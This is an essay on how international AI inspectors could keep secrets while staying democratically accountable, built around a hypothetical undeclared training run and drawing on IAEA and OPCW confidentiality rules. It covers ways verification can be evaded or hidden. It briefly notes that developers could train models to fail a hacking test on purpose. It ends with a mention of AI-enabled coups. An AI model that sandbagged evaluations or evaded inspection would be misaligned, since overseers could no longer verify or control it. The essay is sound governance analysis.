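# Secrecy and democratic accountability in security-sensitive AI oversight

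## What AI overseers keep secret, and what accountability requires

Security-sensitive AI oversight is the inspection and testing of advanced artificial intelligence by people who learn things in the process that they cannot freely publish. Government institutes and private evaluators already do some of this work. Many proposals would add an international inspectorate to check, on site or through tests and records, whether states or firms keep agreed rules. This secrecy is a problem for democracies because citizens and legislatures are supposed to judge how officials use public power, and they cannot easily judge work they are not allowed to see.

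To see the difficulty, suppose that a group of states, some of them military rivals, has agreed that developers must declare every training run (the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data) above a set size. An inspectorate checks the declarations. Acting on a tip from one member government, its inspectors visit a data centre in another member state, where the operator has declared that the chips only serve existing models to customers. The number of chips matches the declaration, but power records show that for seven weeks the building drew electricity in the pattern of one large training run, and network logs show several thousand chips exchanging data the whole time. The manager blames hardware tests. Then the inspectors find a saved copy of an undeclared model, which proves in their tests to be very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids.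 The manager asks them to stop, because the customer is the country's defence ministry.

The inspectors may certainly tell their own director what they found, but it is less clear who else they may tell. The other member states joined the agreement to hear about such findings, but some of them would also like to know what the ministry is building. The host country's parliament may not know the project exists. Grid companies everywhere would want a list of the flaws. The host country's citizens are paying for the work, and a newspaper may already be asking questions.

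### The nuclear model

No such inspectorate exists for AI, and most proposals for one start from nuclear inspection. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The declarations, inspections and measurements it uses for these checks are called safeguards. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, receives the inspectors' reports, decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the agency has no power to punish anyone itself.

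The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work under the treaty that bans those weapons. Its inspectors visit regularly and can also arrive at about twelve hours' notice when a member state comes under suspicion. It too relies on its members and the Security Council for enforcement.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was an early call by an AI company for "something like an IAEA", an authority that could inspect systems and require audits once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the idea repeatedly in 2026. In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organization that would let the world slow frontier development when necessary. In July, Altman named the IAEA as one model for a US-led forum, alongside aviation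 safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In October, he told OpenAI's staff about three possible endgames, as first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*: an agency like the IAEA, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company far enough ahead to stop everybody else. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), Altman leaned towards the agency but also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime.

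Support also comes from outside the industry. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious disease and must now do the same for AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do. The United States opposed this. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, saw no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Two days earlier, 22 countries had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), but such a declaration does not provide for inspections.

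The analogy with the IAEA has well-known weak points. Wasil notes that the bombs of 1945 had made the nuclear danger plain to everyone before governments founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about when and how the worst AI dangers might arrive. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, likes the idea and thinks computing is easier to monitor than uranium because one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, and one Dutch firm, ASML, are chokepoints in the chip supply chain. But Brundage expects the hundred largest data centres to be far harder to inspect than the ten largest, and warns that a dangerous change, such as switching off a safety feature, might take hours or less.

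Brundage says the proposal requires access and credibility. For access, inspectors must know where the big data centres are, make sure that chips are not disappearing and that nobody is carrying models out on a thumb drive, and audit the systems inside. For credibility, nearly all parties must trust the inspectors to be competent and to care only about the facts. Operators will more readily admit inspectors who keep quiet about what they see, but that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to believe the inspectors, because they can't see the evidence.

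### Three kinds of secret

The inspectors in the data centre hold secrets of three kinds, and the people whom disclosure would hurt differ from kind to kind.

What they learned about the model's skill with grid software is a hazardous capability finding, meaning a test result that shows an AI model can help cause serious harm and whose details could themselves help an attacker. If it gets out, the victims are members of the public who depend on those power grids. The danger depends largely on how much detail gets out. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in the company's own framework. An attacker learns almost nothing from a rating, but could use the flaws themselves or the instructions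 that got the model to find them. The need for secrecy is short-lived, because a list of flaws is mostly of historical interest once engineers have repaired them. Until then, secrecy can also harm the public if it keeps the flaws from the people who could repair them.

The ministry's project is a state secret that the inspectors learned through verification, the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Disclosure could harm the host state, because its rivals could learn where the ministry does its computing, how much computing power it has and perhaps what the computing is for, and use this to plan an attack or match the programme. The government that sent the tip also has a secret to protect. If the operator worked out what had given the project away, that government could lose a source inside the building.

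Commercial secrets belong to the operator and the developer. The most valuable are the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Chip counts are also sensitive, because a competitor could use them to estimate how large a model the firm will be able to train next. Disclosure would most immediately hurt shareholders and employees. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that developers might one day have to file itemized inventories of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that the IAEA collects. The inspectorate would keep these inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Krawec's reason is that confidentiality might make developers more willing to take part, which is sensible but remains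 a guess.

The three kinds of secret overlap. A thief who steals the weights of the grid-hacking model harms both its owner and everyone the thief goes on to attack. The chip count in a private company's building is a trade secret, but it becomes a military secret if the defence ministry rents the building. Officials can also pass off an embarrassing fact as any of the three kinds, though it belongs to none of them. The inspectorate's managers, for example, would have a strong incentive to call it a matter of national security if they had overlooked this data centre for two years.

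### Five things that overseers can hide

An overseer can publish some parts of an inspection and withhold others, and the reasons for and against secrecy differ for each part. People often argue instead about whether the inspection as a whole should be secret.

| What overseers can hide | In the data-centre case | What outsiders then cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The size above which a developer must declare a training run | What would count as a breach |
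| Procedures | How inspectors choose sites, how much notice they give, which records they read | Whether the visit could have caught a careful cheat |
| Evidence | Power records, network logs, the saved model, the tip | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Findings | That an undeclared run took place; that the model can find flaws in grid software | That there is anything to act on |
| Names | The country, the operator, the customer, the inspectors, the source of the tip | Whom to press for an answer |

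Secrecy makes the least sense for rules, because at least the developers bound by a threshold must know it to obey it. It is harder to decide how much of a procedure to publish. Outsiders need to see the general inspection method to judge whether it is any good, but publishing next month's list of inspection sites would defeat the inspections.

Evidence comes from several sources with different owners. Krawec sorts the information the IAEA relies on into what a state reports about itself, what inspectors gather through their own activities, and everything else, from news reports to what states volunteer about other states. For a data centre, the equivalents would be the operator's declaration, the power records and tips. Some information in the third category is already public, such as a satellite photograph of new cooling towers, and needs no protection, but a tip may need more protection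 than anything else in the file. An inspectorate could publish a finding and withhold the evidence for it, or publish both and leave out the names.

### Secret from whom

An AI overseer usually keeps a secret because it doesn't want rivals such as competing firms, hostile states or criminals to learn it. It ends up keeping the secret from the public too, because anything the public is told will also reach the rivals. A legislature is small enough to be briefed in a closed room, so keeping a secret from it is a separate decision that needs its own justification. Officials who say that disclosure would help an enemy have given a reason to withhold information from the public, but they still need to explain why a few members of a defence committee should not know.

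Accountability works differently in international bodies. The IAEA's Board consists of governments, and an AI inspectorate built the same way would probably report to a board that includes the host country's rivals. Keeping the host country's secrets from those rivals might then mean keeping them from the inspectorate's own governing body. National legislatures would also have little direct oversight, because none of them would employ the inspectors. A member of parliament who wanted to know what happened in a data centre would have to ask a minister, who may have been on the board when it decided not to disclose it.

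### What accountability requires

People often use "accountable" as general praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, in which somebody can call an official or organization to account. The mechanism is what matters for an inspectorate, because having scrupulous and open staff doesn't settle who can make them answer for their work.

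*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning any person or body to whom the actor must answer, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must first inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum can then question the actor about both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether the last step is essential, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Audit offices, for instance, usually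 expose waste and leave it to parliament to act on it.

In the data-centre case, the operator must account to the inspectors, and the inspectorate must account for how it used its own powers: whether it looked hard enough, whether it accepted the story about hardware tests uncritically, and whether it was lenient with a powerful member state. Secrecy that protects the operator from its competitors can also keep the inspectorate from being held to account.

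Secrecy can undermine accountability at each step. If the inspectorate hides its finding of an undeclared run, parliament will not know to ask about it. If the defence committee hears behind closed doors that inspectors "identified and resolved an irregularity", its members have some information, but to question it they would need the power records and an engineer who can read them, and rules on secret material may deny them both. If the committee does get the records and concludes that the inspectors were fooled, its members still cannot tell voters, or the colleagues whose votes they need, why the inspectorate's director should go. Secrecy also rules out publicity, which Bovens lists as a consequence in itself.

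Bovens treats transparency as useful but insufficient for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. An inspectorate could put ten thousand pages of network logs online without having to answer to anyone. Conversely, a closed hearing with full records, hard questions and a real power to dismiss meets every part of the definition of accountability, even though the public sees none of it.

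Whether that is good enough depends on what accountability is for. Bovens offers three standards for judging such arrangements. Under the democratic standard, they should give citizens and their representatives control. Under the constitutional standard, they should prevent abuses of power, and under the learning standard, they should help officials get better at their jobs. A closed panel of judges might catch abuses and improve the inspectors' methods but still give voters nothing to base a vote on.

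### Four positions

There are four positions on how to handle secrecy in AI oversight. The first is that inspection requires confidentiality, because states and companies will admit only inspectors who keep what they see to themselves. The second is that secret oversight cannot be democratic, whatever its results. The third, between these two, is that secrecy is acceptable when the public has authorized it through open law and cleared overseers (legislators, judges or inspectors general with permission to see the secrets) check those who keep them. The fourth is that developers should prove they comply through technical methods that reveal only the answer to an agreed question.

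They disagree partly about facts, such as whether states really stop cooperating after a leak, whether cleared overseers find wrongdoing or grow comfortable with the people they watch, and whether any technical method can yet show that a data centre has not been used to train an AI system its owner failed to declare. History and engineering can help answer those questions. The other disagreement is about whether democracy requires that citizens be able to judge what the inspectors decided about the data centre, or only that they could choose the rules and the people who judged on their behalf.

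## The case that inspection depends on confidentiality

If the inspectors in the data-centre case had been required to publish everything they collected, the government that sent the tip would probably have kept quiet to protect its source. The host country might have refused to sign the agreement, or signed it but kept the defence ministry's building off the list of sites open to inspection. The inspectors would then never have learned of the undeclared training run, and neither would the public. People who think inspection requires confidentiality therefore argue that secrecy can leave the public better informed, because an inspectorate that publishes less may find more violations and can still announce them.

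The case for confidentiality depends on two claims. The first is that governments are more willing to admit inspectors who keep what they learn confidential. The second is that governments are more willing to give such inspectors evidence about other countries. The history of nuclear inspection offers some support for both.

### What the IAEA may pass on

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, bars the director general and staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. The IAEA's 1965 inspection rules also required it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

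The detailed rules are in the agreements between the agency and individual states. Most follow a model from the early 1970s, published as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 bars the agency from publishing what it learns under the agreement or passing it to any state, organization or person, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as much as it must share to do its job. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

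These summaries can contain very little detail. *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter of complaint from Iran's ambassador that the IAEA circulated, quotes the relevant clauses of Iran's agreement. A technical supplement to that agreement provides for publishing a list of facilities and the amounts and types of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts a kilogram of highly enriched uranium for far more than a kilogram of reactor fuel. Iran objects that the agency's reports give much more detail, including some quantities to the gram.

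A state can veto these summaries but not a finding that it cheated. Under Article XII of the Statute, the Board must report non-compliance to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would keep the network logs confidential but tell every member that the undeclared run took place. It could publish the country's total declared computing power only with the country's consent.

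Other clauses limit what the agency collects, and therefore what it could leak. It may require only the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the agency must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises, provided it can examine them again later. A state can also object to individual inspectors, and the agency must arrange visits to protect any secrets the inspectors come across.

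### More access in exchange for more secrecy

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from IAEA inspectors. The agency had mostly checked what states declared, and it now wanted powers to look for what they had left out. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that in June 1996 the governments on its Board accepted that more information, wider access and environmental sampling (wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material) would help inspectors find hidden work. They also wanted "strict rules of confidentiality" to cover the information the agency received and the whole verification process.

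A committee with delegates from 61 states then drafted the Model Additional Protocol, which states sign to grant the new powers. According to Iran's letter, the drafters assumed that the Board would adopt a confidentiality regime before the protocol or together with it. The Board generally endorsed such a regime (GOV/2897) in March 1997 and approved the protocol on 15 May. It asked for a supplement to the regime, which a group of experts discussed that November and the Board later adopted.

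This sequence is the best evidence that hosts trade access for secrecy. It proves that governments asked for confidentiality while negotiating, but not that they would have refused the protocol without it, since negotiators often ask for more than they need.

Article 15 of the protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, including principles for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment and procedures for suspected breaches. Under GOV/2897, a state may ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency may not then declassify it without that state's consent. The clause has no expiry date, which matters to historians who want to see the agency's old files.

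The agency made secrecy a routine part of its sampling programme. Its internal guidelines keep samples anonymous during analysis, so laboratory staff do not know whose plant the samples came from, and keep the results confidential. By the end of June 1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, in 26 states. The agency then discussed each evaluation with the state concerned, including any mismatch with what the state had declared.

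### Managed access

Under Article 7 of the protocol, if a state asks, it and the agency must arrange "managed access", which limits what inspectors see to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, meet safety or security rules, or protect commercial secrets. These limits must not stop the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

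The treaty banning chemical weapons lists more concrete ways for a host to protect sensitive information during short-notice inspections. The host may remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and restrict laboratory tests to whether listed chemicals are present. It may ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

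In the data-centre case, the operator could switch off screens showing other customers' work, but inspectors would still need the electricity records for the whole building because computation has few outward signs. Inspectors can recognize a chemical reactor by its size and pipes even when it is covered. Racks of identical chips look the same whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, so managed access that hid the network logs would also hide a violation.

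The United States has turned the rule about keeping documents on the premises into a procedure that companies can use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and nuclear material, sets it out in *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. A company may ask the commission not to send the IAEA particularly sensitive information that the company normally keeps confidential. It must make the request when it submits the information, identify the document or passage and give its full reasons. The commission weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with inspectors, and considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets. If the commission agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can still read the document and informs the company.

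The commission treats keeping a document from the public as separate from keeping it from the IAEA. A company's request for the first does not count as a request for the second, and granting it does not settle whether inspectors get a copy. This is a good model for AI developers, who could show an inspector the record of a training run in a locked room without handing over a file. But the same regulation also lets the commission bar inspectors from examining certain information where US agreements with the IAEA permit. The United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, accepts IAEA inspection voluntarily and on looser terms than most countries. An AI agreement that gave every major power such an exemption would leave inspectors with little to examine in the places that matter most.

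### How the chemical inspectorate handles leaks

The OPCW has a similar duty to protect what it learns about civil and military sites, and its treaty includes an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The annex covers the handling of information, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and breaches of confidentiality. OPCW staff classify confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected. They sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, whereas the duty of discretion at the IAEA has no end date.

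The OPCW also has a more developed procedure for breaches. The director-general must open an investigation when there are sufficient signs of a breach. Staff who broke the rules face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the director-general can waive their immunity so that national courts can try them. The organization is not liable for leaks by its staff. If a dispute over a breach involves both a member state and the organization, it goes to a Confidentiality Commission appointed by the member states. In its 2021 letter, Iran asked the IAEA to consider setting up a similar commission.

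A host state has more reason to trust an inspectorate when it can complain to someone other than the officials it suspects. The commission gives citizens no similar way to complain when they suspect that inspectors have withheld too much information.

### Does secrecy bring in evidence?

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson develop the claim about third parties in the most detail, in *Secrets in Global Governance*. They start from a government that knows another state has broken a rule. Going public would help the government get the offender punished, which they call an incrimination benefit. But it would also show the government's targets how it found out, and they would change their behaviour to avoid detection, which is an adaptation cost. A government that faces both has a "disclosure dilemma" and usually stays silent.

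In the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serb forces went back to destroy the graves. The United States supported the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia but was slow to give it intelligence. The tribunal then held more hearings behind closed doors and began using intelligence as a lead to find other evidence. Carnegie and Carson credit these protections with persuading the United States to share material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

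Publishing a government's conclusion without the sensitive details seldom works, according to an early draft of the theory chapter in Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*. The information is often unusable without the details, and an accusation that omits them looks like propaganda because the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. Showing the raw evidence only to close allies does not help much either. American officials might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear plant, but they also need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

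An international organization can help a government convince other states without making its evidence public, by acting as what the draft calls a "bank vault". The organization receives the evidence, such as a photograph, in confidence. Its experts compare it with what they know from other sources, and the organization circulates their conclusion widely. Other states do not see the photograph, but they hear from a body with less reason to lie than the government that took it. The organization needs secure storage, limited access, penalties for leaks and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement.

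Carnegie and Carson find that almost half of international organizations have some process for handling sensitive information. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reports that their data set covers 106 organizations and that the IAEA began accepting intelligence from member states about one another in the early 1990s. The book's most relevant test is based on that change. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, the chapter on the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson (2020) combined new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency with an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

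One would expect more shared intelligence to raise the number of suspected sites, so a fall suggests that would-be cheats were deterred, though it could also mean that they hid better. The causes are hard to separate because the agency's reforms followed the discovery in Iraq and the end of the Cold War, either of which might have made governments more willing to share intelligence and less willing to build bombs. The finding is good evidence that protection helps to attract tips, but much weaker evidence about whether a host will let inspectors into a building.

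Even protected channels leave some officials uneasy. The Washington Institute, an American research institute, expects intelligence officials worried about sources and methods to resist plans for an intelligence unit inside the IAEA. The agency also risks repeating bad information. After somebody leaked a graph to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), another research institute, warned that careless vetting and handling of outside material would seriously damage the agency's credibility.

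### Why AI inspectors might need to keep more secrets

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several types. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous even without details if it tells people that something is possible. Drawing attention to something already public can also be dangerous if it helps an attacker choose among many options.

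In the data-centre case, the list of software flaws is dangerous. The sentence "this model is very good at finding flaws in grid software" contains no instructions, but criminals could learn from it which software to examine and which kind of model to steal. An inspectorate could therefore publish a general danger rating at once and withhold the specific finding until the software's makers had fixed the flaws.

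Nuclear officials have a similar concern. The IAEA guide *Security of Nuclear Information* advises states to identify, classify and protect sensitive information because people planning an attack could use it. But the IAEA's rules allow its Board, which has 35 member governments, to receive specific information. An AI inspectorate that copied those rules could end up giving working attack methods to that many governments, some of which run hacking units. The inspectorate would need stricter limits on what its board sees, which would make the board less able to check its work.

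Inspection can also become espionage. A nuclear inspector who sees a centrifuge learns something about its design, but an AI inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the whole model. A rival could learn from logs alone how a developer trains its models. A host has reason to fear espionage even if every inspector is honest, because its rivals could break into the inspectorate's computers.

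An official at an existing international organization told Carnegie and Carson that its member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. States still found confidentiality worthwhile because it kept everyone else out. Carnegie and Carson conclude that protection only has to reduce the drawbacks of sharing information enough for the benefits to outweigh them.

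That is less reassuring for AI. The United States and China would be the most important members of any AI agreement, and each is the other's main rival and highly capable of breaking into computers. Storage that only the strongest hackers could breach would therefore fail to protect either country from the other. Collecting as little as possible and examining files on the developer's premises would matter more than secure storage at headquarters.

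### Can the inspectorate hide its own failures?

An inspectorate can also use confidentiality rules to hide its mistakes. Outsiders learned how much inspectors had missed in Iraq only after a war, which is awkward for defenders of confidentiality. But publishing the inspectors' files would probably not have exposed Iraq's hidden programme, because the inspectors had mostly checked sites that Iraq declared. Later inspectors got better at finding hidden work partly because governments gave them secret intelligence, so more confidentiality helped fix the problem.

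Defenders can also say that the reasons for secrecy do not justify hiding how well an inspectorate does its job. It can publish how many visits it made, how often hosts turned its staff away, how long laboratories took and how often its conclusions later proved wrong, with little risk of revealing anyone's design or source.

The current rules go further than this defence can justify. IAEA Regulation 1.06 forbids staff to disclose unpublished information they learned through their work to any person or government, unless their duties require it or the director general authorizes it. The ban continues after they leave. An inspector who believed that managers had ignored a suspicious site would need permission from the head of the same organization to tell outsiders. The Board's wish in 1996 to keep the entire verification process confidential has a similar effect, because outsiders need to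 know something about the process to judge whether inspectors did their job.

Secret evidence can also distort the inspectors' choice of targets without anyone breaking a rule. Governments decide which secrets to share, and the United States shares the most with the IAEA. According to *Briefly Noted*, the book links this to closer scrutiny of countries outside the American alliance system, such as Iran, than of allies such as Pakistan. Carnegie and Carson accept that this gives well-informed states subtle influence. An outsider who sees only the agency's conclusions cannot tell whether it investigated a country because the evidence was strong or because a powerful member kept sending tips.

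Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how often states break it and by making each breach look more threatening to others. They argue that enforcers who understand this publicize some violations and hide others. This may describe governments accurately, but it is a poor principle for an inspectorate. Members joined to learn about violations, and if staff could suppress a finding for the good of the agreement, nobody could tell whether they were being prudent or covering something up.

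Confidentiality is easiest to defend when the inspectorate withholds its evidence and sources but publishes its findings and its own record. Even then, people must trust that its experts read the evidence correctly, so someone with access to that evidence needs to check their work occasionally. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors is the natural choice, but the governments that supply intelligence decide how widely it may be shared.

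## The case that secret oversight cannot be democratic

If the IAEA's Board checks the inspectors' work, 35 governments learn whether the inspectors did it well, and everyone else has to trust those governments' judgment. Some democrats reject that arrangement however conscientious the governments are. They think that citizens do not control a power if they cannot see how officials use it, and that an inspectorate outside citizens' control is undemocratic even if it catches every cheat.

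The view is much older than arms inspection. In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test of justice in *Perpetual Peace*. Under this test, an action wrongs the people it threatens if announcing the principle behind it would make them all resist and so defeat the plan. One of his examples is a state that intends to break its promises to allies whenever its survival seems to require it. The state must hide this intention, because nobody would ally with a government that admitted it.

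An inspectorate could pass this test while keeping many secrets. It could announce that it never names the people who send it tips, and states would still join. It could also announce that its inspectors will arrive without warning, and keep only the dates secret. But it could not announce that it hides its mistakes to keep members paying their dues.

Kant admitted that the test cannot prove that an action is just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide an unjust plan. A superpower could openly declare that no inspector will ever enter its military data centres, and the policy would pass his test.

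Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, was much more hostile to government secrecy. In *The Principles of International Law*, written in 1789, he attacked the rule that let British ministers keep their dealings with foreign powers from Parliament and the public. The same essay proposes treaties to limit the size of armies and a congress of states, with all its proceedings public, to settle disputes. In a footnote, Bentham puts the burden of proof on the defenders of secrecy, who must at least describe a case in which openness would do some specific harm.

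The philosopher Sissela Bok was more cautious in *Secrets* (1982). A Kirkus review quotes Bok's view that secret practices guard intimacy and creativity "yet tend to spread and invite abuse", and reports that Bok found no single criterion for judging them.

These writers object to secret government because citizens cannot consent to it, because it makes more mistakes, and because it hides self-interest. Each objection counts against different parts of an inspectorate's work.

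### Consent

Bentham states the argument from consent: "Over measures of which you have no knowledge, you can apply no controul." British ministers could not tax the nation or keep troops against its will, but they could do both through a secret negotiation that ended in war. Parliament could punish them afterwards, but Bentham thought this nearly worthless, because the majority that kept them in office would have to do the punishing and the war would already have begun.

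In the data-centre case, suppose the inspectorate's board privately agreed to let the defence ministry finish its training run in return for a promise to declare the next one. Voters in the host country would be living with a risk that nobody had asked them to accept, and those in the other member states would be relying on a limit that their own governments had waived without telling them.

A secret rule differs from the many public rules that citizens consent to without reading, because it is also hidden from the people who would check it for them. Hardly anyone studies the tax code, but opposition politicians, journalists and lawyers do, and they raise the alarm when they find something objectionable.

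A better reply is that citizens can consent to secrecy itself. Mokrosinska, in *State Secrecy and Democracy*, argues that governments and legislatures can exercise democratic authority when they keep secrets, rather than suspend it for a good cause. This reply works for the names of informants, since voters can understand what they are giving up. It works less well for the private bargain over the training run, because voters cannot tell from a general permission to keep secrets whether officials will use it to waive the agreement's main rule.

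### The objection to secret law

The argument from consent is strongest against secret rules. Many people who would let a judge read an intelligence report in private would never let a government enforce a law that nobody can read. Bentham similarly wanted negotiations to be public, but said that whatever one thought about those, a concluded treaty must never be secret.

There are good reasons to treat rules differently from evidence. Secret evidence concerns one case, and if the rule is open, everyone knows what that evidence has to prove. A judge who concludes in private that a building drew 80 megawatts for seven weeks is still applying a published limit, and the accused can argue about what the limit means. If the limit itself is secret, people cannot be sure they are obeying it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are enforcing it evenly or changing it to favor a friend.

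The line is harder to draw when officials publish a rule but keep their interpretation of it secret. A public American law let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a court that meets behind closed doors accepted the government's view that the records of nearly every phone call in the country were relevant, an interpretation almost nobody could read. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court considered the same law in open proceedings and ruled that it did not authorize the phone records programme.

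An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way. Its text might require states to declare "large training runs", while a confidential guidance note exempted runs that continue training an existing model. A developer could then build a far more dangerous model without any declaration, and the published text would mislead citizens who read it. An inspectorate that wants to avoid secret law therefore has to publish its interpretations and exemptions along with the agreement. The United States already tests some AI models under an undisclosed framework, which raises the same objection.

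Some thresholds are harder to publish. If a rule covers any model that passes a particular hacking test, publishing the test could teach attackers something and let developers train their models to fail it on purpose. The inspectorate could publish what the test measures and the consequence of passing but keep the individual questions secret, much as a school publishes the syllabus but not the exam paper.

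### Error

Officials who work in secret lose the help of people who know things they do not. Bentham made this point in an essay on publicity in legislatures, where he asked whether a few deputies could possibly possess all of a nation's knowledge. He criticised secrecy in the foreign ministry more harshly, calling it "a dispensation to ministers to save them from the trouble of thinking". Bok similarly argues that secrecy harms judgement, because people who hear no criticism grow attached to stale beliefs and stop noticing that they are wrong.

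The phone-records case supports this, since judges who heard both sides argue in the open reached a different answer from judges who had mostly heard the government's side. In the data-centre case, the manager says the seven weeks of heavy electricity use came from hardware tests, and three inspectors might believe that. If the inspectorate published the power curve without naming the building, hundreds of engineers could say whether any hardware test would produce such a curve.

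But outsiders can correct a mistake only if they do not share it, and Bentham's own essay contains evidence that they often do. He complains that English newspapers of every party insisted that England was always in the right against foreigners. He also concedes that for a hundred years ministers had generally been less eager for war than the public, which had pushed two of them into it. Publicity would not have corrected errors of that kind and might have made them worse. An AI inspectorate that published a weak suspicion about a rival state could provoke the same public hostility.

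The argument from error therefore supports publishing technical methods and data more strongly than it supports publishing accusations. Thousands of specialists can improve a method that uses power curves to tell training from ordinary use. They can add much less to a decision about whether to believe an informant, because they do not know the person.

### Abuse

The argument from abuse is that people who control secrets can use them for their own benefit. Bentham thought secrecy was a perk of office because it let insiders feel important, gave them news that others lacked, and allowed a minister to fill embassies with obedient but undistinguished people, since no outsider would read their work. An AI inspector would have more lucrative temptations. One who knew that a company's next model had failed its safety tests could sell the company's shares, or take the news to a competitor when applying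 for a job there.

Bentham's remedy was to let the public watch the inspectors. *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House* is his plan for a circular prison in which one inspector can see every cell. The head keeper can also see whether the junior keepers do their duty. Visitors, even those who come only out of curiosity, become "witnesses and judges" if the head keeper is unfaithful. Bentham wanted all public establishments open to visitors in this way unless there were very special reasons to close them.

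The public can use documents, as well as visits, to check what government has done. *Blacked Out*, a book on government secrecy, describes public hearings in Indian villages at which campaigners read out the records of local building projects. In Janawad, the records listed projects that did not exist and wages for villagers who had never worked on them. Almost five million rupees were missing. A state commission later found that only one project in seven had been finished, and 26 officials faced corruption charges.

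The villagers could catch the officials because they were the best judges of whether those papers were true. They knew, for instance, whether they had dug a ditch. Citizens who toured the data centre would see rows of cabinets, and few of them could interpret the network logs. The hearings are strong evidence that routine records expose theft, and an inspectorate's expenses, contracts and appointments are records of the same kind, but the hearings are weaker evidence that publishing inspection files would expose a biased inspection.

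Bentham opposed secrecy as a routine privilege of people in power, but he accepted it in some cases. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, an article on his designs for a residence for unmarried pregnant women, shows that he valued concealment where publicity would harm individuals. His essay on publicity also made exceptions, including for information that would help an enemy. By his reasoning, an informant in the data centre has a far better claim to secrecy than the director of the inspectorate.

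### Hidden capabilities and AI-enabled coups

AI makes the argument from abuse more alarming, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. People who seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to hold the streets, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the power on. Some coups have failed because enough of these people refused. AI systems that could do their work would let a very small group manage without them.

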